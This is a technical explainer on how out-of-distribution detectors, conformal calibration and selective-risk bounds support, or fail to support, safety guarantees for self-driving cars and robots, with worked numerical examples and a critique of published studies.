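# Safety guarantees that rely on out-of-distribution detectors in autonomous driving and robotics

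## Out-of-distribution detectors in cars and robots

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unfamiliar an input is to a machine-learning system and raises an alarm when the input is too unfamiliar. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots use neural networks to turn camera images into a description of their surroundings. These networks work well on data that resemble their training examples but less reliably on other data, and their wrong answers often look just like right ones. Engineers therefore add a detector that can hand control to a fallback such as braking. Some also rely on the detector to claim that the system will rarely fail while there is no alarm.

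*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the purpose of a detector with a car that drives by camera. The car's perception network performs semantic segmentation, which means that it assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes that has no class for dogs. If a dog runs across the road, the network will therefore give its pixels a wrong label. A detector is meant for such cases, because greater accuracy on the known classes would not help.

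### Distributions, shifts and thresholds

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. For the car, it represents the whole process that produced the training images, including the particular cities, seasons, cameras and times of day. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats the training data as independent draws from a distribution P_train over pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct output. An input is in-distribution if it comes from P_train and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

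The definition is hard to apply because nobody can inspect P_train, and developers have only a finite sample from it. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of what makes data OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty with a set of small photographs that they brightened in steps. A standard image classifier labelled 93.7 percent of them correctly at the lowest brightness level, then 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent as the level rose. The pictures did not clearly leave the distribution at any step. They argue that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

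Researchers sort departures from the training distribution into two main types. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels keep their meaning (p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same), as when a car trained only on daytime images drives at night. In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes, as with the dog. Usage of the second term varies. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known classes that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the network was trained on summer images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include new classes as well.

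A detector gives each input x a novelty score s(x), which is higher for less familiar inputs. It accepts the input if s(x) ≤ t, where t is a threshold chosen by its designers, and raises an alarm otherwise. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of inputs needing an alarm that it accepts. Raising t lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. A miss can lead to a collision, and with a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means an average of 18 flagged frames a minute on ordinary roads.

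Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly.

### Three boundaries that need not coincide

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system in operation. The question of whether to trust a car's network on a given image can mean three things, and each has its own kind of runtime monitor.

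One meaning concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions under which a system is designed to operate. The idea comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine learning. An ODD might allow driving on city streets by day but exclude snow. Because its rules are explicit, a monitor can often check them with a clock, a position sensor or a rain sensor, without using images.

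"Out-of-distribution" can also mean outside the training distribution. Engineers try to collect data that cover the ODD, but the data have gaps. For example, they may not include a dog on a city street, even though the dog violates none of the ODD's written conditions.

The remaining meaning concerns the network itself. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor would output 0 for inputs in this set and 1 for all others. The scope is specific to one network, so if the developers retrain it with a different architecture or different weights, the scope will probably change even though the ODD and the training data have not. When the output is a quantity such as a steering angle, the network is always off by some amount, so in practice a tolerance replaces strict equality.

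In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the example of a traffic-sign reader to distinguish the three. The first three rows below expand on their examples, and the last row is an example of what Guérin and colleagues call model generalization.

| Sign in front of the car | Inside the ODD? | In-distribution? | Inside the model's scope? |
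|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign with no European counterpart, car built for Europe | no | no | no |
| European sign that appears in only a few training images | yes | debatable | perhaps not |
| European sign with ample training images that the network failed to learn | yes | yes | no |
| Common European sign in unusual glare, read correctly | yes | no | yes |

The "debatable" entry reflects a disagreement over definitions. Hodge and colleagues place the rare sign outside what the model covers. By the strict definition, an input that the training process occasionally produces is in-distribution, though improbable. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can perform badly on rare inputs even when the training and operating distributions are identical. The novelty score may well be high for such a sign, and whether the resulting alarm counts as false depends on which definition the evaluator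 uses.

Training data can also include situations outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues prepared a network to find runways in images from landing aircraft, they checked a public training set of 12,212 images against the range of positions and angles that their ODD allowed. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64 percent, fell within it. Many approaches outside the ODD would have been in-distribution for a network trained on the full set, so they removed the other images before training.

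### How a detector computes its score

Softmax confidence is the oldest of the common scores and takes the least computation. A classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into one positive number per class, with the numbers adding up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence, so that s(x) = 1 − max p(k | x) over the classes k serves as a novelty score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper introduced the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that the classifier is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent. Yet real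 digits tended to get even higher values, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. A detector needs only the ordering of the scores to be right, which is a much weaker requirement than accurate probabilities.

Feature distance looks one step further inside. Before a network settles on a class it computes a list of numbers, its features, written f(x) in this formula. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c over the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

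s(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues use the negative of this score as a measure of confidence. The factor Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the ordinary variation in the features. If the features are uncorrelated, an offset of 5 adds 0.25 to the score for a feature with standard deviation 10, and 25 for a feature with standard deviation 1. In one of their tests, a network trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object was given pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of the familiar photographs, softmax confidence detected 32 percent of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55 percent. Combining several layers and slightly altering each input before scoring raised the Mahalanobis result to 96 percent.

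Ensembles replace the single network with several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train five by default, all on the same data but from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. On familiar roads, the networks give similar answers because they were trained on the same data. Elsewhere their answers can differ, and the amount of disagreement is used as the score. If five networks output steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they output −8, −3, 2, 7 and 12 degrees, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 50. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also have each network output its own variance, which worked better in their experiments than using the spread of the answers alone. All five networks have to run on every frame.

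Another approach examines only the image, not the driving network. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary driving tends to rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a detector based on this error. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving and uses it to set the threshold that should give a chosen false alarm rate. In 72 simulator runs with injected darkness, rain and snow, SelfOracle warned of 77 percent of the crashes and departures from the road, with a false alarm rate of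 1 percent in normal conditions. All of the injected conditions were covariate shifts, so the runs did not test a case like the dog.

Density methods estimate p_train(x) and set s(x) = −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimate, so that improbable inputs score high. This is hard for images because they have so many dimensions, and Sinha and colleagues note that people often model the distribution of learned features instead. The related Mahalanobis score corresponds to the log density of a Gaussian around each class average. Dario and colleagues use a simpler method for runway images. They reduce each image to its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, fit a distribution to the training values of each property, and flag an image if any property lies in the extreme tails. Fog changes these four properties a good deal, but a dog on the road ahead would hardly change them.

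Softmax confidence, feature distance and ensemble disagreement use the network's own features or outputs, while the autoencoder and the four image properties use only its input. Dario and colleagues think monitors should be named according to this difference. An alarm from a score of the first kind may mean that the input is novel or that the network has misinterpreted a familiar one, and nobody can tell which. Dario and colleagues would therefore class such scores as monitors of model scope, although most of the literature classes them as OOD detectors. They also observe that most of these scores were designed for classifiers that give one label to a whole image. A car must find many objects in one frame, and far fewer methods exist for that task.

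### From the camera to the brakes

A robot's software usually forms a chain. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings, prediction forecasts what other road users will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. Detectors attach at the front of this chain:

camera → check on the input → perception network → check on features and outputs → prediction and planner → steering and brakes

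An alarm at either check switches control to the fallback. Dario and colleagues arrange their monitors in this order, with the ODD rules first, then the OOD score on the raw image, and the scope monitor after the network has run. Some cars have no separate planner to receive a warning. In the SelfOracle experiments, for example, a single network mapped the camera image straight to a steering angle.

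Suppose that both checks accept the frame with the dog and that the network labels the dog's pixels "road". The planner receives a description of an empty street and maintains the car's speed. This is a silent failure, meaning that the system fails on an input that the detector accepted. A planner that relies on the camera alone cannot detect the error, but a second sensor can provide a way to do so. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a segmented image with the points returned by a laser scanner. If the network instead labels the dog "person", the label is still wrong, but the car brakes.

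When a detector raises an alarm, the car can switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a human driver, brake, or repair perception itself, for example with a backup sensor, according to Ferreira and colleagues. The simpler controller is the textbook answer, but it is hard to build one that works without learned perception, so systems that depend on cameras mostly fall back on the human driver or emergency braking, neither of which is safe in every situation. Ferreira and colleagues add that most studies of monitoring don't examine what happens after the alarm.

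### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The gamma curve in SelfOracle delivers its false alarm rate only if the errors really follow that curve. Conformal prediction gets by without any such assumption about shape. Applied to detectors, it works by ranking. The engineers set aside n calibration inputs that played no part in training, such as frames from ordinary drives, and compute their scores s₁, …, sₙ. For a new input with score s they then compute a p-value:

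p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

They flag the input if p is at most α, the false alarm rate they have chosen. (Some papers, among them *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), use scores that are low for strange inputs, and count in the other direction.)

Suppose n = 19 and α = 0.10, and the three largest calibration scores are 7.1, 8.4 and 9.6. If a new frame scores 9.0, one calibration score is at least that high, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and the detector raises an alarm. If another frame scores 8.0, two calibration scores are at least that high, so p = 3/20 = 0.15 and the detector accepts the frame. This is equivalent to using a fixed threshold at the second-largest calibration score, 8.4. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the procedure this way, computing the threshold once and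 then comparing each new score with it.

If the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that reordering the 20 frames doesn't change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top two and raises a false alarm is therefore 2/20, or 10 percent. Ties can only make the p-value larger and an alarm less likely. For scores without ties, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives general bounds on the probability of a false alarm, which is at most α and at least ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where the brackets round down to a whole number. With 19 calibration frames and α = 0.01, the lower bound is zero, and the detector would never raise an alarm because the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. A rate of 1 percent needs at least 99 frames, and a rate of one in ten thousand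 needs at least 9,999.

The 10 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but a particular car carries only one. If the scores in that set came out low by chance, every later frame gets a smaller p-value than it should, and the car raises more false alarms than promised for as long as it keeps the set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that p-values computed from a shared calibration set depend on one another. This matters for detectors that combine evidence over time. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) argues that a single frame is too weak a basis for an alarm, and tests whether a run of p-values looks independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The paper assumes that p-values from familiar data have both properties, but with one shared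 calibration set this is only approximately true. The approximation improves as the set grows.

Conformal calibration works with any of the scores described above. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), an early application to driving, used an autoencoder-based score, among others, for a simulated emergency brake and a simulated self-driving car, and reported very few false alarms. But the calibration uses only ordinary frames, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag unfamiliar ones. If the engineers replaced the score with a random number, the detector would still flag 10 percent of familiar frames, as guaranteed, but it would also flag only 10 percent of the frames with a dog in them.

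## What a guarantee conditioned on a novelty score says

A calibrated false alarm rate describes only the detector, but a safety argument for a car has to cover the whole system, in particular how often it fails when there is no alarm. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that for automated driving it may suffice to give evidence that the network's error rate on inputs within the detector's threshold κ, which raise no alarm, is below a limit ε_err chosen beforehand.

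Part of the appeal is that established safety rules fit neural networks badly. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, found that about two in three of the software techniques that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, prescribes for the most serious hazards either do not apply to machine learning or would need adapting. As a substitute, he varies the detector's threshold and plots the failure rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, which gives safety engineers a number to set requirements on.

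### Two probabilities

Let F be the event that the system fails on an input X, by whatever standard the developers have set. The failure rate among accepted inputs is

R(t) = P(F | s(X) ≤ t)

and the conditional guarantee is

Pr{R(t) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − δ.

The rate ε refers to future inputs, while δ refers to chance in which calibration data the team happened to collect. If a hundred manufacturers each calibrated a car on their own data with δ = 0.05, about five of them could end up with a false bound, and they would not be able to tell from their data.

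Statisticians have long studied classifiers that can decline to classify an input, and they call R(t) the selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended the idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. One of their motivating examples is a driving network that hands control to a human. Their target has the form given above.

Many of the relevant theorems come from conformal prediction, which can also attach a set of possible answers to an input, such as {car, truck}. Engineers calibrate these sets to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, and a failure means the set omits the true answer. The basic guarantee, like the false alarm rate, is an average over calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that it also holds for a single calibration set of size n, with confidence 1 − δ, after adding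 √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the error rate. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 95 percent confidence, a nominal error rate of 5 percent becomes 8.9 percent.

### Averages, accepted inputs and single scores

A failure bound can have one of three strengths:

- averaged over all inputs: P(F) ≤ ε
- averaged over accepted inputs: P(F | s(X) ≤ t) ≤ ε
- at each score value: P(F | s(X) = u) ≤ ε for every u ≤ t

A bound on the average failure rate over accepted inputs does not hold at each score, though people can easily read it that way. Suppose that nine tenths of the accepted frames score far below t and fail at a rate of 0.2 percent, while the other tenth score just below t and fail at 8.2 percent. R(t) is then 1 percent. If the car spends an hour in thin fog that puts nearly every frame just below the threshold, it will fail on about 8 percent of them. The bound remains true because the average also includes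 many hours of clear weather, when failures are rare.

A bound at each score value would rule this out, but it is hard to get for a score that varies continuously, because every calibration frame may have a different score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that without any assumption about the distribution, a predicted probability can match the observed frequency only if the score divides the inputs into at most countably many groups, even with unlimited data. Their result applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a system fails. In practice, engineers would sort the scores into bins and calibrate each bin separately. This would give them a bound for the bin just below the threshold, but the bound would still be an average over the frames in that bin.

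### Why no useful bound holds at every input

Passengers would prefer a guarantee for the street in front of them, P(F | X = x) ≤ ε for every x, but no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk proved a version of this result, and so did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

The proof compares two data distributions. In the first, x is an input whose exact repetition has probability zero, as is true of every point when inputs are continuously distributed. A region around x can be made so small that all n calibration inputs will almost certainly fall outside it. The second distribution is identical outside this region, but inside it the true answer is always some arbitrary y. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same under both distributions, so a method that uses only these data must give almost the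 same prediction set at x. Under the second distribution, the guarantee requires the set to contain y with probability at least 1 − ε. Since y was arbitrary, the set must contain each possible answer with at least that probability.

For a quantity such as a distance, the prediction set therefore has infinite length with probability at least 1 − ε. For a classifier, Vovk's result implies that the expected size of the set is at least (1 − ε) times the number of classes. With 20 classes and ε = 0.05, the set would contain at least 19 classes on average.

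The theorem also applies to a system with a detector if an alarm, which is uninformative, stands for the set of all labels and an accepted prediction stands for a set with one label. Any two labels must each be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, so both are in it with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Only an alarm includes both labels, so a method that guaranteed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at every such input, whatever the distribution, would have to raise an alarm with probability at least 99.98 percent.

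Inputs that recur exactly are an exception, because the team can calibrate on the repetitions. This doesn't help with camera images. A digital camera can produce only finitely many, but there are so many that a calibration drive will practically never contain the one the car meets next. Estimating the failure probability at x is limited in the same way as bounding it. That probability is the conditional mean of a variable that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several papers with similar impossibility results for conditional means.

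Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker demand might be achievable. They required the error rate to be at most α within every group that makes up at least a share q of all inputs. A crude way to meet this requirement is to keep the error rate over all inputs at or below αq. With this method, keeping the error rate to 5 percent in every group as large as a tenth of the inputs means keeping the overall rate to 0.5 percent. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can meet the requirement with essentially shorter prediction sets than such crude constructions give.

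The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every group, however contrived. Barber and colleagues show that useful bounds become possible for a restricted family of groups. The bounds depend on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. The groups that a detector accepts at different thresholds are nested, because no threshold accepts a frame and rejects a more familiar one. Their VC dimension is therefore only 1, which makes a guarantee possible over the accepted inputs as a group, though not for each input.

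An average error rate only weakly limits the error probability on individual inputs. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average error rate is α, the error probability exceeds α/q on at most a fraction q of inputs. For an average of 1 in 10,000, at least 99 percent of inputs therefore have a failure probability of 1 percent or less. For 99.99 percent of inputs, the bound rises to 100 percent and is useless. This leaves the rarest situations without a bound, and they may well be the ones that worry a safety engineer.

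### The selection error

An error rate measured on all inputs does not carry over to the accepted ones. Suppose a team tests a network on 1,000 inputs and finds 50 failures, a rate of 5 percent. The detector accepts 500 of the inputs. If all 50 failures are among those, the rate among accepted inputs is 10 percent. In general,

P(F | accepted) ≤ P(F) / P(accepted)

and the two sides are equal when every failure is on an accepted input. A good detector would put most of the failures among the rejected inputs instead, but the overall figure of 5 percent cannot show whether it did.

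The fewer inputs the detector accepts, the further the error rate among them can rise above the overall rate. If it accepts 95 percent of inputs, a 5 percent overall rate can become at most 5.3 percent among those accepted. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a much larger increase in an analysis of drug-discovery data, where researchers looked only at compounds that a conformal method had labelled "active". The nominal error rate was 1 percent, yet more than 30 percent of those labels were wrong. This is consistent with an average error rate of 1 percent if no more than about one in thirty compounds was selected.

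A car's planner bases each maneuver on only some of the frames that the detector accepts. Suppose the car changes lanes only when the network reports a gap, which happens in 1 percent of accepted frames. If the failure rate over all accepted frames is 0.1 percent, the rate in frames with a reported gap could be as high as 10 percent. Bounding the failure rate for lane changes would require calibrating on accepted frames in which the network reports a gap.

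### Calibrating on accepted inputs only

The repair is to apply the same selection to the calibration data. The team first fixes the threshold t, using other data. It then runs the detector and the network on fresh calibration inputs, discards those that score above t, and counts the failures k among the n that remain. The upper bound on R(t) is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

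where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were b. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that this bound is the tightest possible in the setting, and that simpler formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality approximate it with some slack.

Discarding inputs is harmless here because the same fixed rule filters the calibration inputs and the new ones, so those that pass are still exchangeable. Jin and Ren generalise this idea. For a selected new input, they calibrate only on a reference set, the calibration inputs that could have swapped places with it and led to the same selection.

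Their method covers an important case for detectors, where the threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores, as in the conformal procedure that flags the most novel-looking 10 percent. They prove that the reference set is then the calibration inputs on the selected side of the threshold. The team can therefore use the same inputs to place the threshold and to calibrate the prediction sets, provided it places the threshold using only the scores and not the failures. The resulting guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and does not come with the confidence level 1 − δ.

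### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The best result a team can hope for is that no accepted trial fails. With k = 0, the equation for b reduces to

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so n = ln δ / ln(1 − b).

For b = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, n is 29,956, so the team needs that many independent accepted trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. With one failure, the team needs about 47,400 trials, and with two, about 63,000. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 46,000 trials even without a failure.

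For rates this small, the number of calibration points needed depends heavily on the formula. Vovk's simple formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs more than ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) points, or about 150 million in this case. The exact binomial calculation needs only 30,000 because a run without failures is strong evidence that the rate is close to zero.

This result requires independent frames, which are hard to get from driving. A camera with 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and 17 minutes of driving is too little to certify a car. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usual assumption of independent inputs fails when a robot acts over an extended period, because its observations are correlated in time. If frames a minute apart were independent, the team would need 500 hours of accepted driving to collect 30,000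 of them. Even that is optimistic, because frames from the same rainy evening are still correlated through the weather.

The team must also define a trial. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one failure every five and a half minutes on average if a trial is a single frame at 30 frames per second, but one every 167 hours if a trial is a minute of driving. The team needs a reliable correct answer to compare with the system's output in every accepted trial, or it cannot know that the failure count is zero.

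Guarantees for narrower score ranges require more trials. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 in each of ten score bins, with 95 percent confidence that all ten bounds are true, the team would have to divide δ by ten. It would then need about 53,000 failure-free trials in each bin, or 530,000 in total, and the bin just below the threshold may fill very slowly.

### Tuning the threshold on the same data

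The zero-failure formula gives too optimistic a bound if developers pick the threshold t by looking at the failures. For example, they might start with a high t, find three failures among the accepted calibration trials, and lower t until the detector rejects all three. The remaining trials then contain no failures because the developers chose t to exclude them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ among the thresholds they try. Their algorithm searches for the most permissive threshold whose bound meets a target, halving the range at each step, so m calibration inputs require about log₂ m steps. Each step uses δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ instead of δ to compute the binomial bound. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure chances, which is δ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, 16 steps raise the requirement from 30,000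 to about 58,000 failure-free accepted trials.

However, their proof sketch has a gap. It applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, but the search picks each new threshold based on the failures at earlier ones. A team can avoid the problem by listing candidate thresholds before it sees any failures and dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, this requires about 60,000 trials. A team that sets aside separate data for tuning doesn't need the correction.

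In their main experiment on small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5 percent of images. They ranked images by softmax confidence, chose thresholds on about 5,000 images with δ = 0.001, and tested them on another 5,000. For a target error rate of 1 percent, the classifier accepted 78.6 percent of the test images and was wrong on 0.92 percent of those, just under the computed bound of 0.99 percent. The bound also held for the five other targets, from 2 to 6 percent. Both sets of images came from a random split of the same collection, so the experiment confirms the bound under ideal conditions but does not test it on unfamiliar inputs.

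The bound holds for any score, but a bad score makes the target harder to reach. If the confidences had been random numbers, the error rate among accepted images would have stayed near 6.5 percent at every threshold, and the method could not have certified 1 percent at any useful acceptance rate. In this respect the conditional guarantee requires more of a detector than a calibrated false alarm rate, which even a random score can achieve.

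### What happens when novel inputs arrive

All of these bounds apply to inputs from the distribution that supplied the calibration data. Suppose those data contained only familiar, in-distribution frames, and that a share π of the inputs on the road is novel. The detector accepts a share a of familiar inputs, and the certified failure rate among those accepted is ε. It also accepts a share m of novel inputs (its miss rate), and the system fails on a share r of those.

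A random input is familiar and accepted with probability (1 − π)a, and novel and accepted with probability πm. Multiplying each by its failure rate and dividing by the total probability of acceptance gives the deployed failure rate among accepted inputs:

R = [(1 − π)aε + πmr] / [(1 − π)a + πm]

Take a = 0.95, ε = 0.0001, π = 0.01, m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, and consider a million frames. Of these, 990,000 are familiar. The detector accepts 940,500 of them, and the system fails on about 94. The other 10,000 frames are novel. The detector accepts 2,000 of them, and the system fails on 1,000. Overall, the system fails on about 1,094 of the 942,500 accepted frames. That rate, about 0.00116, is nearly twelve times the certified rate, even though the detector flags 80% of the novel frames.

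The detector is still useful in this example. Without it, the system would fail on 5,099 of the million frames, assuming the same failure rate of 0.0001 on familiar frames. But more than nine tenths of the remaining silent failures come from novel inputs, so further work on familiar inputs would achieve little. Even if the failure rate on familiar inputs fell to zero, R would be 0.00106.

For small π, the formula is close to ε + πmr/a, so the deployed rate depends mainly on the product of π, m and r. Dividing any one of the three by ten lowers the deployed rate to about 0.00021. To keep the deployed rate within twice the certified rate by improving the detector alone, the team would have to cut the miss rate from 20 percent to below 2 percent.

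A team cannot estimate any of these three numbers from familiar data alone. Suppose it calibrates on 30,000 street scenes without a dog. The scenes could equally well come from a city where dogs never run into the road or from one where it happens every day, so the team can't use them to estimate π. To estimate m, it has to run the detector on novel inputs. To estimate r, it has to run the network on the novel inputs that the detector missed, which may not be typical of novel inputs in general.

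The gap would close if novel inputs were as common in the calibration trials as they are on the road. In the example, the team would then expect about 35 failures among 30,000 accepted trials and could not have certified a rate of 1 in 10,000. Cheng and colleagues recommend collecting data in roughly this way. Manufacturers would first sell the sensors as part of a driver assistance feature, which owners use in all reasonable situations, and then sample from everything the fleet records over, say, a year. The data should include natural scenes from outside the intended operational domain, so that the team can find cases the detector wrongly accepts. The team could then estimate all three numbers for the kinds of novelty the fleet meets during the year, but not for kinds that first appear later.

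### Five premises

To get from a certificate on calibration data to a car that is safe on the road, a safety argument needs five premises.

1. The calibration proves the stated property. The bound has to concern failures among accepted inputs, which neither a false alarm rate nor an error rate over all inputs does. The trials must be independent, and the team must have fixed the threshold beforehand or corrected for tuning it.

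2. The detector flags enough novel inputs. How many is enough depends on how common novel inputs are and how often the system fails on the ones that get through.

3. Acceptance implies that the model is reliable. Cheng and colleagues make this a requirement on the detector: it should report an input as out-of-distribution whenever the network is uncertain about it, so that the accepted inputs lie entirely within the region where the network is certain. They add that a network can also be overconfident, and suggest checking its certainty by making small random changes to the input and seeing whether the prediction holds.

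4. Accepted inputs in deployment resemble accepted inputs in calibration. This can fail without any new kind of object. More fog than in the calibration drives would shift frames towards the threshold and raise the average failure rate, even if every foggy frame resembled one in the calibration data. Some bounds allow for a limited shift, but they need an assumption about its size.

5. An alarm leads to safety in time. Cheng and colleagues count the system's output as correct whenever it reports "uncertain", and R(t) likewise leaves out every flagged input. On the road, an alarm helps only if the driver or the brakes respond before the car reaches the obstacle, and if the response is not itself dangerous.

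## What can be proved about a detector's false alarms and misses

Several research groups have published theorems that bound the false alarm rate, the miss rate or both for a detector on a robot or car. The first premise is that the calibration proves the stated property. Whether a theorem supports this premise depends on which rate it bounds and for which inputs.

### False alarms on familiar pedestrians

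*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, a controller for a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A model predictive control (MPC) controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The car forecasts the pedestrian's path with an ensemble of ten small neural networks, each of which predicts the pedestrian's next position from the last 14. The novelty score ρ is the largest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions, which is their variance in the direction where they differ most. When ρ exceeds a threshold C, the controller discards the forecast and switches to a cautious fallback.

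To set C, Contreras and colleagues took one random time step from each of 100 recorded trajectories, because steps from the same trajectory are correlated. They then placed C at the 97th smallest of the 100 scores. The usual conformal ranking argument gives

P(ρ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 1 − 97/101, or about 4 percent,

for any new score that is exchangeable with the calibration scores. This is an average over calibration sets. For one fixed set, the true acceptance rate follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters 97 and 4. (The main text of the paper has the two parameters in reverse order, which would mean that the detector accepts only 4 percent of familiar inputs. An appendix has them right.) It follows that one calibration set in twenty would give a detector with a false alarm rate above 7.6 percent. With 1,000 calibration points,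 Contreras and colleagues calculate a probability of about 90 percent that the rate lies between 3 and 5 percent.

Contreras and colleagues tested the detector in simulation on ten pedestrians whose trajectories they had held back. When the pedestrians crossed as recorded, the detector flagged 12 of 270 checks, a false alarm rate of 4.4 percent. In ten further runs, each pedestrian crossed normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car at full speed, which they call "insurance fraud". The detector missed 20 of the 230 checks after the change, or 8.7 percent. In an appendix, they acknowledge that only the false alarm rate has a guarantee.

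The 8.7 percent miss rate also depends on how long the runs lasted. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned, two in each run, and the checks were about a fifth of a second apart. If the runs had been twice as long, the same detector would have had about half the miss rate. It would be more useful to report that the detector caught all ten attacks, each about half a second late.

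The calibration has a weakness that Contreras and colleagues do not discuss. They set aside one time step from each of the 100 trajectories for calibration and trained the networks on the remaining steps. The training data therefore included inputs almost identical to those in the calibration set, from the same pedestrians. Calibration scores may be lower than scores for new pedestrians as a result, which would put the true false alarm rate above 4 percent. The measured rate of 4.4 percent does not suggest a large effect, but it comes from only ten people.

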